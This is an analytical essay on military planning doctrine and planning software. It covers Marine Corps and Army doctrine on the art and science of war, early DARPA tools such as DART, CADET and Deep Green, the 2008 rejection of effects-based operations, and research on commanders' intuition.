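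Some nonlinear systems also multiply small errors. Suppose a planner's error about the position of an enemy column doubles every hour. An error of 1 kilometre at noon will grow to 8 kilometres by three o'clock. If the planner's information is eight times as accurate, the error starts at 125 metres and reaches 8 kilometres at six o'clock. Each further eightfold improvement in accuracy adds only three more hours. In general, if errors double every *T* hours, a planner who starts with an error *e* and can tolerate an error *L* can predict *T* log₂(*L*/*e*) hours ahead.

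The arithmetic supports the Marine Corps' view that technology cannot remove uncertainty. The same limit applies to human planners, so the arithmetic doesn't favour them over machines. The advantage goes to whoever starts with the smaller error or revises the plan sooner. Meteorologists, whose errors grow in the same way, run computer models many times from slightly different starting points to see how far the forecasts spread. Planning software can do something similar, although military planners, unlike forecasters, also face deliberate deception.

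A force also has to be unpredictable to its enemy, and the Marine Corps tells leaders to avoid set rules and patterns. For example, an attacker may be able to cross a river at either of two equally good sites, when the defender can guard only one. If the attacker chooses the northern site 70 per cent of the time, a defender who notices the habit can guard that site and be right 70 per cent of the time. Tossing a coin cuts that to 50 per cent, the lowest figure the attacker can guarantee. Software can easily make random choices, which people do badly. But software that always gives the same answer to the same question may be more predictable than any general, especially to an enemy who has a copy.

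The Marine Corps' remedies for uncertainty are simple and flexible plans, preparation for likely contingencies, standing procedures, and initiative among subordinates. None of these requires a human planner, so the argument from uncertainty is an objection to rigid plans, whether a person or a machine writes them. Simple plans help because tired people have to carry them out, and they would help just as much if a machine wrote them. A machine can prepare for more contingencies than a staff can, and subordinates' initiative doesn't depend on whether the planner is human.

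The claim that every situation is unique is a better argument for human planners. A program trained on past cases may fail when it meets one unlike any of them, and people may need fewer examples to adapt. Warfighting does not compare the two, and the software of 1997 could not draft a plan from a description of an unfamiliar situation. The manual also says that Marines can practise the art of war only in free-play exercises, because scripted scenarios lack an opposing will. That advice supports testing machine planners against a live opponent.

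### From human fighters to human planners

Much of the 1997 chapter concerns the people who fight. They feel fear and exhaustion, and a blow that breaks one enemy's will may strengthen another's. Bombardment usually matters more for its effect on morale than for what it destroys. All of this would remain true if a machine wrote every plan, since people would still carry out the plans and other people would resist them. It would become less true only if machines also replaced the fighters.

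*Warfighting* then turns from fighters to commanders. It argues that because technology cannot reduce the human dimension of war, a philosophy of command must rest on human characteristics rather than on equipment or procedures. This argument works for leadership but not for drafting courses of action. Frightened people trust a commander who shares their danger, which is one reason the Marine Corps wants commanders well forward. A timetable for exhausted troops has to allow for their exhaustion, but a planner can do that without being exhausted.

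A planner needs to judge how people will behave. The Marine Corps calls moral forces "impossible to quantify", and it rejects any doctrine that reduces war to ratios of forces, weapons and equipment. A program that counted only tanks would deserve that criticism, but a planner can make a reasonable guess about morale without measuring it exactly. Intelligence officers judge it from reports of desertions and surrenders and from complaints in captured letters. A language model can read the same material, though only trials can show whether it judges morale as well as the officers do.

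The Marine Corps also combines a claim about ability with a rule when it writes that technology "cannot and should not attempt to eliminate humanity" from waging war. There would be little point in forbidding something impossible. The Marine Corps likewise tells its members not to use equipment to lessen the human element of command. Its reasons are mostly practical, such as the value of boldness, trust and imagination, so they would be weaker if a machine made a force more effective. They give less support to the claim that a person must be in command whatever the results.

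The pages on decisions allow for more calculation than the first chapter suggests. The Marine Corps expects intuition to dominate at lower levels and in fast-changing situations. At higher levels, or when there is time to plan deliberately, it expects decision-makers to analyze and compare several options. Machine planners do much of their work in those conditions. Clausewitz, by contrast, thought theory would work best at low levels. The two views are compatible if junior officers rely on intuition mainly because they lack time, which constrains software much less.

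### One decision-maker or many

The U.S. Marine Corps considers complete control by a single decision-maker inconsistent with the nature of war because war is too complex. This limit applies to machines as well as generals. A division consists of regiments, battalions and smaller units down to the fire team, a handful of Marines. Each unit adapts to its own situation with incomplete information, and the course of the battle emerges from all these local decisions.

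This is partly a matter of capacity. If a force has 1,000 small units and each faces a new decision every ten minutes, someone has to make 100 decisions a minute. No general could do that, but a computer might. Knowledge is harder to centralize, because a competent subordinate on the spot usually understands the situation better than a distant superior, and sensors only narrow that gap. The enemy can also jam radio links, and a unit that depends on a central computer would then have to wait or improvise.

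A force could instead give each battalion its own copy of the planner. That would avoid the objection to a single centre, but identical copies tend to make identical mistakes. If ten commanders each misread the enemy one day in ten, independently, all ten will be wrong together about once in ten billion days. If they all follow copies of a program that misreads the enemy just as often, and the copies always fail together, all ten will be wrong one day in ten. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the risk of a general collapse is far greater. Human commanders aren't fully independent either, since doctrine exists partly to give them a common way of thinking.

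The Marine Corps warned in 1997 that information technology would tempt leaders to keep precise control of their subordinates. A good machine planner would add to the temptation, because a senior commander could use it to direct every platoon and believe that the results justified doing so.

### Analysis and synthesis

The U.S. Marine Corps' companion manual on planning, *MCDP 5* (1997), describes how to prepare for a future that nobody can predict. The Marine Corps Association's *The MCDPs*, a summary of the series, links the science of war to analysis and the art of war to synthesis, judgment and creativity. Analysis breaks a problem into parts, while synthesis combines parts into something new.

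The U.S. Marine Corps uses this distinction in its current planning procedure. Conceptual planning sets the aims and the broad idea of an operation, and is mainly synthesis. Detailed planning is mainly analysis, and turns the idea into tasks such as loading ships or assigning aircraft to targets. Functional planning, for activities such as logistics and intelligence, has elements of both.

Detailed planning is the easiest part to turn into a procedure, and so into a program, because the objective is already chosen and planners can check details such as whether a ship is overloaded. Conceptual planning is harder because someone has to decide what is worth achieving. In 1997, the line between the two also roughly matched the limit of what computers could do. It no longer does, because language models can draft a concept for an operation as readily as a list of tasks. The concept may be poor,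 but someone has to show that case by case.

Authority is a firmer basis for the boundary. The commander normally directs conceptual planning because it matters most, and could go on doing so even if a machine drafted better concepts. But details also influence the concept. The Marine Corps points out that deployment schedules can dictate how a commander uses a force. Suppose a commander keeps the concept and leaves the schedules to a machine planner. If the machine's schedules show that the ships can't arrive in time for three of four possible landings, they largely determine which operation the commander chooses, so the commander needs someone who can check them.

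### Revisions since 1997

A change in April 2018 made the language of *Warfighting* gender-neutral. The U.S. Marine Corps stated that the change affected no other content, so the passages on technology and calculation still date from 1997. The 2018 date is not evidence that anyone reconsidered them in light of newer software.

The Marine Corps reassesses manuals of this rank every ten years, but Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Corps had not updated most of them, including *Warfighting*, since they first appeared. The logistics manual was an exception, with a new edition after 26 years. The Marine Corps does not appear to have issued or announced a newer edition of *Warfighting* since that report.

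The Marine Corps has been more active in developing concepts and plans separate from *Warfighting*. *Publication and Availability of First to Fight* (2026), a Marine Corps administrative message, announced that the Commandant had approved a new operating concept in January 2026. Defense One (2026) reported that generals had previewed Ground Combat Element 2040, a new plan for ground forces.

The planning procedure is more likely than *Warfighting* to change soon. When the U.S. Marine Corps amended the procedure in January 2026, it also committed to planning a complete rewrite or major revision. The procedure covers how a staff develops, war-games and compares courses of action, so machine planners could enter Marine doctrine there without any change to *Warfighting*.

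## Early planning programs and the rejection of effects-based operations, 1991 to 2008

Planning software entered American headquarters before the Marine Corps revised *Warfighting*. In the winter of 1990–91, US Transportation Command, which arranges military movement by sea, air and land, used a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) to plan part of the American deployment to the Persian Gulf. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had paid for DART.

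### DART and the move to the Gulf

The details of a large American operation plan are in a database that lists every unit and cargo, where each starts, where it must go and when. Creating or changing such a database often took longer than the crisis it was meant for, according to *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992). Planners who tested a plan in a simulation often waited days before they could act on the results.

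DART put the database on the planner's own workstation, with maps and graphs. The planner entered the ships and aircraft available and the capacity of each port. DART then simulated moving the listed loads and plotted when they would arrive and how busy each port would be. Suppose a plan delivers 8,000 tons a day to a port that can unload 5,000. After ten days, the port has a backlog of 30,000 tons, or six days' work. The planner could see this on a graph, send some of the cargo elsewhere and run the simulation again.

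Berliner and colleagues reported that planners could correct a plan within minutes of running a simulation. BBN, the company that led the work, reported a more modest improvement for the whole job in *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), with routine analysis of a plan falling from three days to one. Both figures can be right, because a faster simulation shortens only part of the work. People also often claim that DART's savings repaid thirty years of AI research, but accounts differ on whether that means DARPA's spending or the whole government's.

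DART seems to have met little resistance, probably for several reasons. Its functions were "not new capabilities", as Berliner and colleagues put it, because planners already did all of this work on slower machines that frustrated them. The developers installed the first version in August 1990, just as the build-up in the Gulf began, and then rewrote it around what Transportation Command's planners asked for. Soldiers also already considered this work part of the science of war, and no one thought generalship depended on calculating port backlogs by hand. Planners who doubted a predicted arrival date could check it against the ship's actual arrival.

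During the Gulf War, more than 100 airlift missions a day flew to the Gulf, each typically a three-day round trip through seven or more airfields. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* describes the system that the Military Airlift Command and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built to schedule them.

DARPA's researchers soon moved from planning transport towards planning the operations themselves. In early 1992, they demonstrated a program called SOCAP at Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East. With guidance from a planner, SOCAP produced several outline plans for an operation. A second program expanded them into lists of units and supplies, and DART checked whether the transport could move them. BBN describes this as a demonstration, and it did not have DART's wartime success.

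### How CADET expanded a sketch

The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, or CADET, took over a larger part of the staff's work. Development began in 1996 with funding from the Army and later DARPA. An officer drew a course of action on a screen and described it in 2 to 20 high-level tasks, such as seizing a hill. In about 20 seconds, an ordinary laptop turned this into a schedule of up to 500 detailed actions, with routes, timings, supplies and expected losses. In the Army's procedure, this step is the war game, which *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes as the most time-consuming part.

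CADET followed rules that its developers had drawn from experienced officers. It repeatedly took the most urgent or most constrained task, broke it into smaller ones, found units and routes for them, and estimated the resulting fuel use, ammunition use and casualties. It added 10 to 20 actions at a time so that each batch could reflect the timings and losses in earlier batches.

CADET used the same rules to add enemy actions to the plan. For example, when one brigade has to pass through another's positions to attack, the crowded troops make a good target. CADET looked for enemy artillery within range, added an enemy bombardment to the schedule, and then gave friendly units the tasks of finding the guns and firing back. It stopped after this action, reaction and counteraction because further steps added detail without helping the users.

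This only partly answers Clausewitz's objection that the enemy reacts. An enemy who foresaw the return fire might choose not to shell the crossing at all, and Kott and colleagues concede that a large part of the plan would then be wrong. They gave up searching for an optimal plan to gain speed and steps that an officer could follow.

The program calculated expected losses with a formula adapted from the work of the military historian Trevor Dupuy. If *A* is the attacker's strength and *D* is the defender's, adjusted for terrain and posture, the attacker's losses vary with (*D*/*A*)<sup>0.41</sup> and the defender's with (*D*/*A*)<sup>−0.41</sup>. Doubling the defender's strength therefore raises the attacker's losses by about a third and cuts the defender's by about a quarter. The developers adjusted the formula until it agreed with the estimates of military professionals, so the program's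 calculations were based partly on officers' judgment.

CADET also left some judgments to officers. If a unit was going to run short of ammunition, the program finished the schedule anyway and marked the problem in colour. The developers had found that officers often knew a way round such problems or would accept the risk.

### The comparison with human staffs

While collecting rules for CADET, the developers met officers who described tactical planning as more art than science and dismissed any attempt to automate it. Others expected the program to help beginners, or feared that its plans would be simplistic and easy for an enemy to predict. The developers responded with a blind comparison in about 2002, when *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2002) mentioned that experiments were under way.

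A test of CADET used five scenarios from recent Army exercises, all brigade attacks but with different terrain, forces and schemes of maneuver. Each included the original sketch of the course of action and the synchronization matrix that a human staff had written by hand. This matrix is a large table with times across the top and activities such as artillery and logistics down the side. CADET produced its own matrix from the same sketch, and a retired Army officer changed 2 to 3 per cent of the entries.

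The developers then made two versions of every matrix, which gave 20 packages. They tidied the spelling and abbreviations in copies of the human matrices to make them look machine-made, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistencies to copies of CADET's. Nine judges, mostly serving Army and Marine colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four packages without knowing who or what had produced them. No judge saw the same scenario twice. The judges graded each plan for correctness and feasibility, for completeness, and against the usual standard in the Army, with 5 meaning typical quality.

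| | Human staff | CADET and one editor |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade, all versions | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Average grade, original style only | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Scenarios won (one was a draw) | 2 | 2 |
| Work per plan | About 16 person-hours | About 0.4 person-hours |

The count by scenario comes from *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016), and the rest from Kott and colleagues, who found no statistically significant difference in quality. This does not show that the plans were equally good, because the trial could easily have missed an advantage of a whole grade for either side. Nine judges graded four packages each, which gives 36 gradings, about 18 for each side. The grades had a standard deviation of about 2, so the margin of error on the difference between the averages is roughly 1.3 grades.

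The plans' appearance may have affected their grades more than whether a person or a machine wrote them. The averages for the four kinds of package ranged from 3.9 to 5.0, and the other figures imply that human plans made to look like a machine's got the 5.0. The same plans in their original style got 3.9. With so few gradings, this gap could also be chance. Some judges disliked CADET's long, detailed matrices and seem to have assumed that staff officers had wasted time on them.

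The saving in time is much harder to dismiss, although the figures are rough. Nobody recorded how long the human staffs took, so the 16 hours come from people who had attended similar exercises and remembered four or five officers working for three or four hours. CADET's 0.4 hours exclude the time needed to enter the sketch. If that took one officer an hour, the advantage would fall from forty times to about eleven, which is still large.

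CADET did part of the work that officers had said no program could do. It worked out the details of every plan in the trial, but a person had supplied the idea for each one. No one tested the plans against a live opponent, so the judges' grades could not show whether an enemy would find them predictable.

### Officers using the software

In a separate experiment at Fort Leavenworth, the Army's Battle Command Battle Lab joined CADET to tools for drawing and describing a course of action, to see what happens when a staff works with such a program. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) lists the worries that prompted the trial. Officers might come to command "by the book and by numbers", lose their intuition, or depend on equipment that could break. Soldiers often say that a map, unlike a computer, is still usable with a hole in it.

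Eight majors and lieutenant colonels, with 11 to 23 years of service, took part over three days. After four hours of training, they split into two groups of four. On the second day, one group planned a brigade operation by hand and the other with the software. On the third day, they swapped methods and planned a similar operation. Each group had to produce three courses of action and a full matrix for the one it preferred.

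The group using the software changed only 10 to 15 per cent of the entries in its matrix. In the war games, both groups' plans finished the mission in about the same time and with similar losses. The software looked likely to save several hours, nearly all of it in working out the details. Drawing the sketch on a screen could take as long as drawing it on paper.

Rasch and colleagues found no sign that the software made plans less imaginative, which they attributed to officers being free to draw whatever they liked. The trial gave sceptics no supporting evidence, but two sessions with eight people could hardly reveal a loss of intuition that might take years to develop. The researchers did not claim statistical significance, and two of the three had worked on the technology they were testing.

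The CADET experiment revealed a problem related more to automation bias than to creativity. The officers had trouble reading the program's matrix, although its format was familiar. The experimenters suspected that a matrix works as shorthand for the person who has thought the plan through, but much less well for others. If so, officers may leave a machine's plan unchanged either because they agree with it or because they can't follow it, and the small number of edits doesn't show which.

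CADET remained a prototype. It influenced a later DARPA program called RAID, and some of RAID's technology reached the Army and Marine Corps.

### Deep Green

DARPA's most ambitious planning project of the period was Deep Green, which began in about 2008. Its name recalled Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. DARPA wanted to give an Army commander a continually updated view of how a battle might develop, so that the staff could prepare plans before needing them.

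The commander would sketch a plan, and a component called Blitzkrieg would simulate it against the enemy's possible actions to produce a set of futures. Blitzkrieg was not supposed to generate plans of its own. Another component, Crystal Ball, would use incoming reports from the battle to estimate how likely, useful and flexible each future was. If the fighting moved towards a future the staff had not planned for, the system would warn the commander.

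The difficulty is the number of possible futures. If each side has three options at each of five decision points, there are nine combinations at every point and 9<sup>5</sup>, or 59,049, different battles. Crystal Ball would have had to discard most of them early. It could also choose only among options that someone had put into the simulation, and nobody can list everything an enemy commander might do the way a chess program can list every legal move.

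DARPA closed the project in the early 2010s, and the Army never fielded the complete system. Stopping it did not require anyone to argue that command is an art. The closure is also weak evidence that the idea could not work, because many research projects end this way for lack of money or a willing customer.

### The enemy as a network

Effects-based operations provoked a much sharper argument. This was a planning method rather than a program, though it relied heavily on databases. US Air Force planners developed it around the air campaign of 1991. They started from the effect they wanted, such as silencing an air-defence network, and worked back to the few targets that would produce it. For example, forcing the crew to flee a headquarters makes it as useless as destroying it would, and takes fewer bombs.

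US Joint Forces Command, which developed and tested new methods for all the services, made this more elaborate. Analysts would describe the enemy as a set of connected political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information systems. In each system, people, places and things were nodes, and the relationships between them were links. The command called this system-of-systems analysis. The results went into an operational net assessment, a shared and constantly updated body of knowledge that matched each desired effect with the nodes to act on, the action to take and the resources to use. In principle, a planner could use it to look up how to put pressure on a government.

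Such a picture needs a lot of information. A model with only 500 nodes has 124,750 possible pairs, and analysts have to decide which of them matter. Predictions also become less reliable as the chain of effects gets longer. Suppose aircraft destroy a substation, which cuts the power to a radar station, which leaves a missile battery without radar. If each step is 95 per cent likely to follow from the last, the whole chain works about 86 per cent of the time. Now suppose the power cut is meant to hurt factory owners, who complain to a minister, who persuades the president to withdraw the army. A chain of five such steps, each 70 per cent likely, works about 17 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent is also largely a guess, and the bombing may make the president more stubborn.

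### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, Joint Forces Command tested these ideas in Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost about $250 million and combined real and simulated forces. The American side, Blue, used an operational net assessment to plan effects-based operations against an unnamed Gulf state. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the other side, Red. He had headed the Marine Corps' combat development command when the Corps revised *Warfighting* in 1997.

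Van Riper expected Blue to listen to his radios, so he sent orders by motorcycle messenger. When Blue's fleet came close and demanded his surrender, he struck first with a mass of missiles and small boats, and sank more than a dozen simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers restored the ships and continued the exercise. They later restricted what Red could do, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest. Joint Forces Command replied that it had real troops waiting to take part and a list of concepts that it could not test if the war ended in the first few days.

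An exercise can reasonably restart after an upset so that thousands of people can still practise. But once the controllers had limited Red's choices, Blue's later success was no evidence that it could predict a free opponent. Red's opening attack was a better test, because Blue knew Red's networks in detail and still did not predict what Red's commander would do. However, it was one attack in one simulation, and a surprised staff using any other method might have lost the same ships.

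### Mattis's memorandum

On 14 August 2008, General James Mattis, the Marine who then led Joint Forces Command, ended the command's support for effects-based operations in a memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Assessment of Effects Based Operations (Updated)* (2008) reproduced the memorandum, which introduced longer guidance that two military journals later published. The command would immediately stop using, sponsoring or exporting the terms "effects-based operations", "operational net assessment" and "system-of-systems analysis" in its training, doctrine work and support for officers' education. Roosevelt, a reporter for Defense Daily, wrote that the guidance went to the training and doctrine commands of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Mattis could not order those services to change their manuals.

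Mattis's central argument in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* was that an adaptive enemy and an endless number of variables make it scientifically impossible to predict accurately what an action will lead to. He plainly meant this less broadly than he wrote it, since taken literally it would rule out all planning, including the plans with "achievable ends" that he wanted instead. He accepted the effects-based method for what he called closed systems, such as power grids, railways and road networks, where analysts can measure an effect, but he objected to treating a government or a society in the same way.

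Mattis also had the practical complaint that the promise of prediction had given American headquarters a "counterproductive information appetite", and that they needed ever larger staffs to satisfy it. He wanted leaders to state their intent in plain words and let subordinates act on it. He quoted Clausewitz on chance, uncertainty and friction, and told his command to keep emphasizing the art of command.

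Mattis drew his main evidence from Israel's war against Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006. The Israeli army had adopted a version of effects-based operations, in language that many of its officers could not understand. Some advocates of the method believed that precise air attacks could paralyse an enemy with little help from ground troops. The war went badly for Israel. Mattis added that air strikes alone had been ineffective in Iraq in 1991, over Kosovo in 1999 and in the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that the method had produced mediocre results in exercises.

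This evidence is uneven. Mattis acknowledged that the Israeli army had performed poorly for several reasons. An army could also believe that air power can win alone without modelling its enemy as a network, or the reverse. Kosovo is an awkward example because Yugoslavia gave way without a ground invasion, though historians disagree about how much the bombing contributed. The mediocre exercises bear more directly on the method, but Mattis gave no figures for them.

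The US Army had also concluded, in 2007, that the concept had no place in its doctrine, and its operations manual of February 2008 rejected the more mechanical parts. Joint doctrine had already dropped most of them.

### The defenders' replies

The memorandum set off what Small Wars Journal's *More on EBO (Updated)* (2008), quoting the newsletter Inside Defense, called a "passionate debate". One reply, Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood*, argued that Mattis had attacked a corruption of the idea. It went back to earlier doctrine and argued that the original principles neither required perfect intelligence nor held back initiative on the battlefield, and that practice had drifted away from them. That may well be true, but Mattis was responsible for what headquarters were actually doing, and he too wrote that people had misapplied the method.

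Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* reports a bolder case that airmen made for effects-based operations. They credited the destruction of Iraqi forces from the air in 1991 with probably saving thousands of American soldiers and marines. They also used the Iraq war to argue against Mattis. The American commander in 2003 had planned for the main fighting but not its aftermath, and a method that began with the desired outcome might have exposed the gap. This is a strong argument for asking what a war is supposed to achieve, but a weaker one for operational net assessment. A staff can ask that question without a model of Iraqi society, and a model might have given it false confidence in the answer.

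Small Wars Journal noted that *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal, printed Mattis's guidance beside Tomislav Ruby's reply, whose title called effects-based operations "more important than ever". The Air Force never gave up the idea. Some years later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* reported that a forthcoming Air Force manual would strongly support an "effects-based approach". The head of the service's doctrine centre described this as a way of thinking about, planning and executing operations, which is much more modest than a promise to predict how a society will behave.

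### Would a method that worked have survived?

Doctrine about the nature of war clearly helped Mattis stop effects-based operations. He could draw on it for a respected language in which to object and for an existing alternative, commander's intent. But effects-based operations had also disappointed many of its users, so he never had to choose between the doctrine and a successful method. His guidance includes nine criticisms that the Army, the Marine Corps and others had made, some of which would no longer apply if the method's predictions proved accurate.

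| Criticism of effects-based operations | Would accurate predictions answer it? |
|---|---|
| Assumes more predictability than anyone can achieve | Yes |
| Cannot anticipate how complex systems will react | Yes |
| Requires unattainable knowledge of the enemy | Yes, if the predictions used information that staffs could get |
| Discounts passion, imagination and willpower | Mostly, since good predictions would have to allow for them |
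| Is too prescriptive and over-engineered | Partly |
| Centralizes control and encourages micromanagement | No, and it might make this worse |
| Puts the staff in the lead instead of the commander | No |
| Fails to give subordinates clear and timely direction | No |
| Uses confusing terms | No |

The remaining criticisms would concern who decides and how orders reach the people who carry them out. A commander could answer several of them and still use the method by personally choosing the plan and issuing short orders in ordinary language. Centralization would be harder to resist, because a headquarters that could foresee the results of its actions would have a good reason to tell its subordinates exactly what to do. Mattis's case for leaving subordinates free rested largely on the belief that no headquarters could foresee those results.

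## The US Army's mission command and the evidence on intuition

Mattis told leaders to state their intent and let subordinates act on it, an approach the US Army calls mission command. The Army's current mission command manual, from 2019, says that command depends on actions only people can perform. The manual relies partly on a theory of intuition that psychologists have studied since the 1980s.

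### The Prussian reforms and the general staff

The U.S. Army traces mission command to the reforms Prussia made after Napoleon destroyed its army at Jena in 1806. The reformers saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and could respond sooner if they had the authority.

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought planners could work out an army's mobilization and first concentration in detail, but that no plan was certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He therefore wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. In his view, a general who kept intervening took over a task that belonged to others, "whose effectiveness he thus destroys", and gave himself more work than he could do. The German army wrote these ideas into its regulations in 1888, and they became known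 as Auftragstaktik, roughly "mission tactics". The commander sets a goal and a time limit and supplies the resources. The subordinate plans the rest and may depart from earlier orders if the local situation requires it.

American generals sometimes worked the same way. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and do as much damage as he could to the enemy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan early. Sherman replied within a week. He restated the purpose in his own words and added that he would keep the Confederates too busy to send troops against Grant, which showed Grant that he had understood.

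Delegation also had drawbacks. In August 1870, a Prussian division commander attacked a strong French position at Spicheren on his own initiative, and neighbouring units hurried to help him. The French withdrew, but the Germans lost more men, and the battle upset Moltke's plan for a larger encirclement. Both supporters and critics of delegation can cite this battle. The German army later lost two world wars, largely because of its enemies' greater resources and its own leaders' strategy, so its history is weak evidence for or against the claim about results.

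The Prussian reforms also produced the general staff, which took over much of the commander's planning. It chose its officers by examination and trained them with war games, map exercises and rides over real ground. Its railway planners prepared timetables long before a war. In 1870, the railways carried about 460,000 men to the French frontier in eighteen days. The historian Trevor Dupuy, whose work supplied CADET's casualty formula, argued in *A Genius for War* (1977) that the Prussians had tried to turn genius into an institution so that the army would not depend on finding another Frederick the Great.

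By 1870, well-trained Prussian officers with timetables were doing much of what Clausewitz had expected of one gifted individual, and they defeated a French army that Napoleon III led in person at the start of the war. Their success weakens any appeal to Clausewitz's idea. King William I of Prussia held the supreme command throughout, although Moltke was much the better planner, so a commander can keep the authority while relying on someone else's plans. Machine planners would separate planning from command much further, since Moltke's staff officers shared the commanders' training and many later held commands themselves.

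### How the Army's terms changed

Mission command has been the US Army's preferred style of command since the 1980s. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) links its revival after 2012 to Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralized control could not keep up with events. The wording of the doctrine has changed quickly. The Army replaced its September 2011 manual in May 2012, and by then it was using "mission command" where it had once written "command and control". It brought the older term back in 2019.

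| Term | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | Gives way to "mission command" | Returns, with the definition that all the services share |
| Mission command | A philosophy, a group of staff tasks, and the system that supports them | One approach to command and control |
| Art of command | Has a formal definition | Loses its formal definition, but the phrase stays |
| Science of control | Has a formal definition | Loses its formal definition |
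| Information | The meaning that a human assigns to data | Data organized and processed to give context |

Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, give the Army's reasons. The phrase "mission command" confused people because it had come to mean a philosophy, a set of tasks and a collection of computer systems. The older term also matched the language of the other services and of allies. Colonel Rich Creed, who directed the Army's doctrine office, said that soldiers and senior leaders had asked for the distinction.

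The new terms changed less than the table suggests. The 2019 manual still describes the art of command as the creative and skilful exercise of authority, in almost the same words as the definition it dropped. It also kept commander's intent, mission orders and initiative. New wording could not make officers delegate, either. In 2019, the US Army War College's online journal, War Room, reported on 52 student papers about mission command, which identified barracks bureaucracy as one obstacle to it. The Army can evidently rewrite its vocabulary within months without changing how headquarters work. Staffs could also start relying on machine planners years before anyone revises the doctrine to reflect it.

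The Army does not appear to have replaced the 2019 edition. USAREUR-AF's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft list from the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, still listed the 31 July 2019 edition in March 2026. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance issued by the vice chief of staff in October, repeats that "war remains a human contest of wills". Its foreword also calls for an Army that can sense, decide, move and strike faster. The Army could use machine planners to gain that speed without contradicting its description of war.

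### What the 2019 manual reserves for people

The U.S. Army begins its chapter on command by saying that an individual commands, never a headquarters or a group. It then describes command as more art than science, partly because command "depends on actions only human beings can perform". Elsewhere in the same manual, it gives a milder reason, that command involves intangible elements. In the matching passage from 2012, the Army called command a human skill but did not say that only humans could have it.

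The Army divides command into authority, responsibility, decision-making and leadership, but it does not list the actions that only people can perform. The law gives commanders their authority and responsibility, and people will keep both as long as the law reserves them for people.

Leadership means influencing people by giving them purpose, direction and motivation, partly through example. When General Matthew Ridgway took over a retreating army in Korea in December 1950, he intended to meet every commander in the battle area and their men face to face before deciding whether to hold or attack. He wanted to judge how firm they were, and they could judge him too. They could not judge a program's courage, because the program would not be risking anything.

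The Army describes decision-making as centred on choosing the course of action most likely to accomplish the mission. Machine planners already recommend courses of action, so the manual's claim here is about ability, and the dispute can only be about how well the planners do it.

As it did in 1997, the Army assigns measurable matters such as fuel consumption to the science of war. It calls control, the regulation of forces in line with the commander's intent, "more science than art" because control relies on measurement and analysis. But its list of the factors that bind a unit includes ethical and legal limits alongside movement rates, and nobody can look up an ethical limit in a table the way they can a rate of march. The Army also accepts that control needs some art, so its division between art and science does not match a division between people and machines.

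The Army's 2019 definition of information gave software a slightly larger role. In the Army's four levels of meaning, processing turns data into information, analysis turns information into knowledge, and judgment turns knowledge into understanding. In 2012, only a human could supply the meaning that turned data into information, but the 2019 wording allows software to do it. The Army didn't present this as a shift of human work to machines, and it still leaves the final step to the judgment of commanders and staffs.

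Army doctrine also distinguishes explicit knowledge, which can be stored in files and databases, from tacit knowledge, which exists in a person's mind. Tacit knowledge includes intuition, workarounds and the ability to adapt, and the Army calls it "the purview of individuals, not technology". The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous by observing that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognize a friend's face, for example, but few can explain how they do it.

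This was an obstacle for programs like CADET, whose developers had to get officers to put their rules into words. Learning systems do not need stated rules. A programmer who cannot describe a face can give a program a million photographs, and the program will pick out features that its designers cannot put into words either. Telephones were already recognizing their owners this way when the manual came out. If tacit knowledge means skill that nobody can write down as rules, the Army's statement was already out of date when it was published. If it means knowledge held in a human mind, the statement is true by definition and irrelevant to how well a machine can plan.

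A narrower version of the claim is still reasonable. A brigade commander may know that the engineer captain's bridges are always finished two hours later than promised, and that two battalion commanders don't speak to each other. A machine planner doesn't know these things because nobody has entered them in a database, and nobody would ever enter some of them. The commander can correct the plan to account for them if there is time to read it closely.

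### Klein's fire commanders

The Army describes intuition as reaching a conclusion without expressly knowing how, normally by recognizing patterns. It quotes the psychologist Gary Klein, whose research on the subject the Army had helped fund. In the mid-1980s, Klein and two colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. The commanders usually thought of one option and used it, although the researchers had expected them to compare two.

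In a case Klein made well known, a lieutenant led a crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. Water had little effect on it, the room was too hot, and the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and soon after, the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about. He could not explain his decision at first and put it down to a sixth sense.

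Klein called the process recognition-primed decision-making. A commander recognizes the situation as a familiar kind, and so has a sense of which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what usually works. If, as in the kitchen, events don't match the expectations, the commander looks for a better explanation. If the usual action seems doubtful, the commander imagines carrying it out and adjusts it wherever it goes wrong, turning to a different action only if no adjustment helps. The chosen action is good enough to use but may not be the best available.

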